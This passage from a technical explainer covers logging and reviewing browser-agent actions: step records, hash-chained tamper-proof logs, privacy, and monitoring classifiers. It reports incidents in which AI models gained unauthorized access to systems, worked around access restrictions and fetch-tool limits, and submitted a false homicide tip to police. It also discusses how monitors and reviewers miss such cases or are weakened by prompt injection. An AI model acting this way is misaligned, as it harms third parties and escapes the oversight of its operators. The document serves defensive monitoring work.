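| 1 | Element index | The snapshot that assigned the number 16, and the element the executor actually clicked |
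| 2 | CSS selector | The page's code at the moment of the click, and which element the tool chose if several matched |
| 3 | XPath | The page's code at the moment of the click |
| 4 | Screen point | A screenshot, the size and scroll position of the viewport, and the element at that point when the click landed |
| 5 | Script | The page's code, and the requests the browser sent while the script ran |
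| 6 | Site function | The version of the function that ran, its result, and the requests it sent |

Line 1 is the least informative, because almost any page with enough controls has an element 16. The snapshot usually shows which element that was, unless the index was stale.

Line 2 is easy to read only because the shop's developer chose a meaningful `id`. If the button's `id` were `btn-2`, the operator would need the page's code to understand that line too.

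For line 4, the log should contain both the point the model gave and the point the executor clicked. With only one of them, Han's scaling error would have been much harder to find. For a button drawn on a canvas, the operator has to rely on the screenshot.

Line 5 submitted the form without pressing any button. A longer program may also contain branches, such as "order if the total is under £40, otherwise save", and the code alone doesn't show which branch ran.

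Line 6 shows the purpose of the action most clearly, but it doesn't show how the function carried it out. If a function misnamed `save_for_later` placed the order, its log line would look harmless. The function's version matters because a developer may have rewritten the function since it ran. Web verbs can include logging hooks for such details, but the operator then relies on the function's author to use them properly.

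### What to record at each step

The executor normally has to find the element before it can click it, so it can write down the element's role and label at almost no cost. A fuller record of the unwanted purchase might look like this:

```
time:         2026-12-05 14:02:11
user request: "Save the kettle for later"
snapshot:     text and screenshot, saved as 7f3a
reason:       "I will click Save for later."
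command:      click("16")
element:      button "Place order"
origin:       https://shop.example
text entered: none
requests:     POST https://shop.example/orders, accepted
page change:  checkout form replaced by "Thank you for your order"
approval:     none requested
```

If the record includes the model's stated intention as well as its command, an operator could see within seconds that the model meant to press element 15 but wrote 16. From the command alone, the operator might suspect a stale index, a prompt injection or a user who had changed their mind.

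Network requests are important to record because a page can act without a command from the agent. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on ChatGPT Atlas, the agent typed into a form that submitted itself. A log of the agent's commands would include the typing but not the submission. The request that sent the data would appear in a log of network requests.

A log of commands misses pasted text, so the executor should record what the field contains after each text entry. It should also record the origin of the frame that received the text, not just that of the surrounding page. When a user is asked to approve an action, the record should include the exact question they saw as well as their answer, because a vague or misleading question makes "Allow" weak evidence of consent.

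Even this record covers only what happens in the browser. It shows that the shop accepted a request, but not whether the shop charged the card. With an order number from the confirmation page, the operator could ask the shop.

The executor should write each command to the log before running it and add the result afterwards. If the browser crashes during a purchase, the log still shows that the agent tried to make it. The operator can see that the result is missing and should check whether the purchase went through before repeating the command.

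The agent itself should have no way to edit the log. In case studies of models that act against a user's instructions, Anthropic lists altering records and mislabelling a transcript among the behaviours that developers can now measure. A hijacked agent with file access could do the same on an attacker's behalf. One standard protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

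```
h(1) = H(entry 1)
h(n) = H(h(n-1), entry n)
```

`H` is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes if the text changes. Altering entry 5 changes every fingerprint from the fifth onward. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine.

Developers can get part of this record from Playwright. Its tracing feature, meant for debugging tests, can save a session's network requests and snapshots of the page around each action. But Playwright receives only the finished command, so the agent's own software has to record the user's request, the model's reason and any approval. An administrator who buys a finished product should check whether its export includes individual steps, because a copy of the conversation might contain only the request and the agent's final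 message, such as "I've saved the kettle for later", which in this case would be false.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Most of a record's size comes from the snapshots. Take an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day with 20 steps each, and assume 100 bytes per command, 400 kilobytes for a long accessibility tree and 300 kilobytes for a screenshot:

```
commands only:   1,000 × 20 × 100 bytes = 2 MB a day
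with snapshots:  1,000 × 20 × 700 KB    = 14 GB a day, or about 5 TB a year
```

Compressing page snapshots would considerably reduce the storage they need, and the software could store only the parts of a page that changed. An operator could also keep full snapshots only for important actions, but the software would then have to recognize those actions in advance.

Privacy is probably the more serious drawback. An agent that looks up an address in the user's webmail leaves a copy of the inbox page in the log, including messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Anyone who breaks into the log can read them. Deleting snapshots after perhaps 30 days and keeping only small fields, such as the element's label, reduces this risk but also destroys evidence of anything noticed later.

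The log shouldn't contain passwords. With credential placeholders, the executor can record `type_secret('password')` and the field that received the password. An operator can then see that the agent typed a password into a public comment box, but can't see the password itself. Other parts of the log can still expose it, since a screenshot may show it and the login request contains it. Session cookies in later requests might also let a reader of the log enter the account without the password.

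Replacing a secret with its hash protects it well only if the secret is long and random. A computer can hash every possible six-digit login code in about a second and find the one that matches.

### The stated reason and the recorded event

In the example record, the reason and the element disagree, a kind of mismatch that Shahnovsky and Dror found fairly often in older models.

A stated reason is still useful. If the reason were "The review says to order immediately", the operator would look for a prompt injection on the page. But the reason is text that the model generated, so it can be incomplete or wrong, and a hijacked model can write a false one.

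A reason can also be wrong because the model received wrong information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. A reviewer who trusted the model's account of its situation could easily conclude that nothing real had happened, so the addresses the model contacted are much better evidence.

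### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a broader set of incidents, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. It sorts them into four groups. It omits many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organizations' systems, so the last two columns here are inferences about what a log would contain.

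| What Claude did | What the bare command might look like | What would help a reviewer recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A web address or a piece of typed text | The full text sent and the server's reply |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | A click on a numbered element | The form's contents and the button's label |
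| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | An ordinary page request | The earlier requests that the site refused |
| Used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | A short, unfamiliar address | The address it redirected to |

Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal and less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents.

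The best-known case began on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, and filled in the form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. It began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned seeing someone on a particular street who matched the description. The page named that street, but the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

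The model's instructions ruled out buying things, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general. A program that checked the log against this list could have approved the whole run, because a `fill` and a `click` don't look destructive. To recognize the problem, a reviewer would need the text the model entered and enough of the page to see that the form went to the police.

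Anthropic told the police about the submission on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the submission, somewhat longer than the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it that the police called "unacceptable". The police hadn't known about the incident until then. They checked the website's records and found the tip, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

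The police therefore had the message but didn't know that an AI had written it. Anthropic's records were good enough to identify the model, the task, the instructions and the exact words. The weakness seems to have been review rather than logging, because a detailed record doesn't help until someone looks at the right part of it. Part of the delay may also have come after Anthropic noticed the tip, which better logs can't shorten.

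The case also shows the risk of deleting records early. If Anthropic had kept snapshots for only 30 days, it would have deleted those of the page and the form seven weeks before it contacted the police.

Fortune reports another incident, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. These are probably the visa forms mentioned in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). On a form with 20 fields, an agent that stops in time and one that doesn't may produce the same first 20 commands and differ only at the 21st. A reviewer who samples a few steps from each run would usually miss this difference.

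Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny. This suggests that the company didn't consider its existing monitoring sufficient.

### Searching millions of records

Anthropic's search for the cybersecurity incidents shows how review can fail even when the records exist. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

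The next scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages:

1. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

People couldn't realistically have done the second stage. At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 153,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work.

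The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of how many unknown ones the scan would miss. Even a scan that detected only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. The result also doesn't cover milder incidents, among which Anthropic counts the cases in its October report.

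The first stage wouldn't work for browser agents, because nearly all their runs contain web addresses. A better filter might look for requests that change something on a website, such as form submissions. Software can do this with little computation if the log includes network requests, but not if it contains only lines like `click("16")`.

Reviewing a log afterwards can't undo a purchase or a false tip, so Anthropic has also added a classifier that checks actions during the run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might well have missed the police tip, since that model's task was to use live webpages.

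### How much a model reviewer catches

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, evaluated a reviewer that reads conversations instead of browser logs. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction telling the same model to assess the conversation. The model reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the model's working memory.

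With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%, which sounds low but can produce a lot of work when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful by the stronger classifier's standard:

```
harmful and flagged:    0.78 × 1,000   = 780
harmless but flagged:   0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
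share of flags correct: 780 / 10,770   ≈ 7%
```

About 13 of every 14 flags would then be false alarms, so the priority score matters a great deal to the people reading the flags. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

The 78% figure comes from comparing one classifier with another, so it doesn't count harm that both missed. It also can't be applied to browser agents without new tests. The harmful part of a conversation is often the request itself, but in a browser run it may be one click among dozens, on a page that the reviewer can judge only if the log includes it.

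Self-assessment is less reliable if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the model that assesses the run has read the same hostile page. A separate reviewer doesn't share the agent's whole history, but if it reads the snapshots, it reads the injected text too. The software could give the reviewer only the user's request, the elements clicked and the requests sent. That would keep out most hostile text, but without the page the reviewer couldn't have known that the Philadelphia website contained no description to match.
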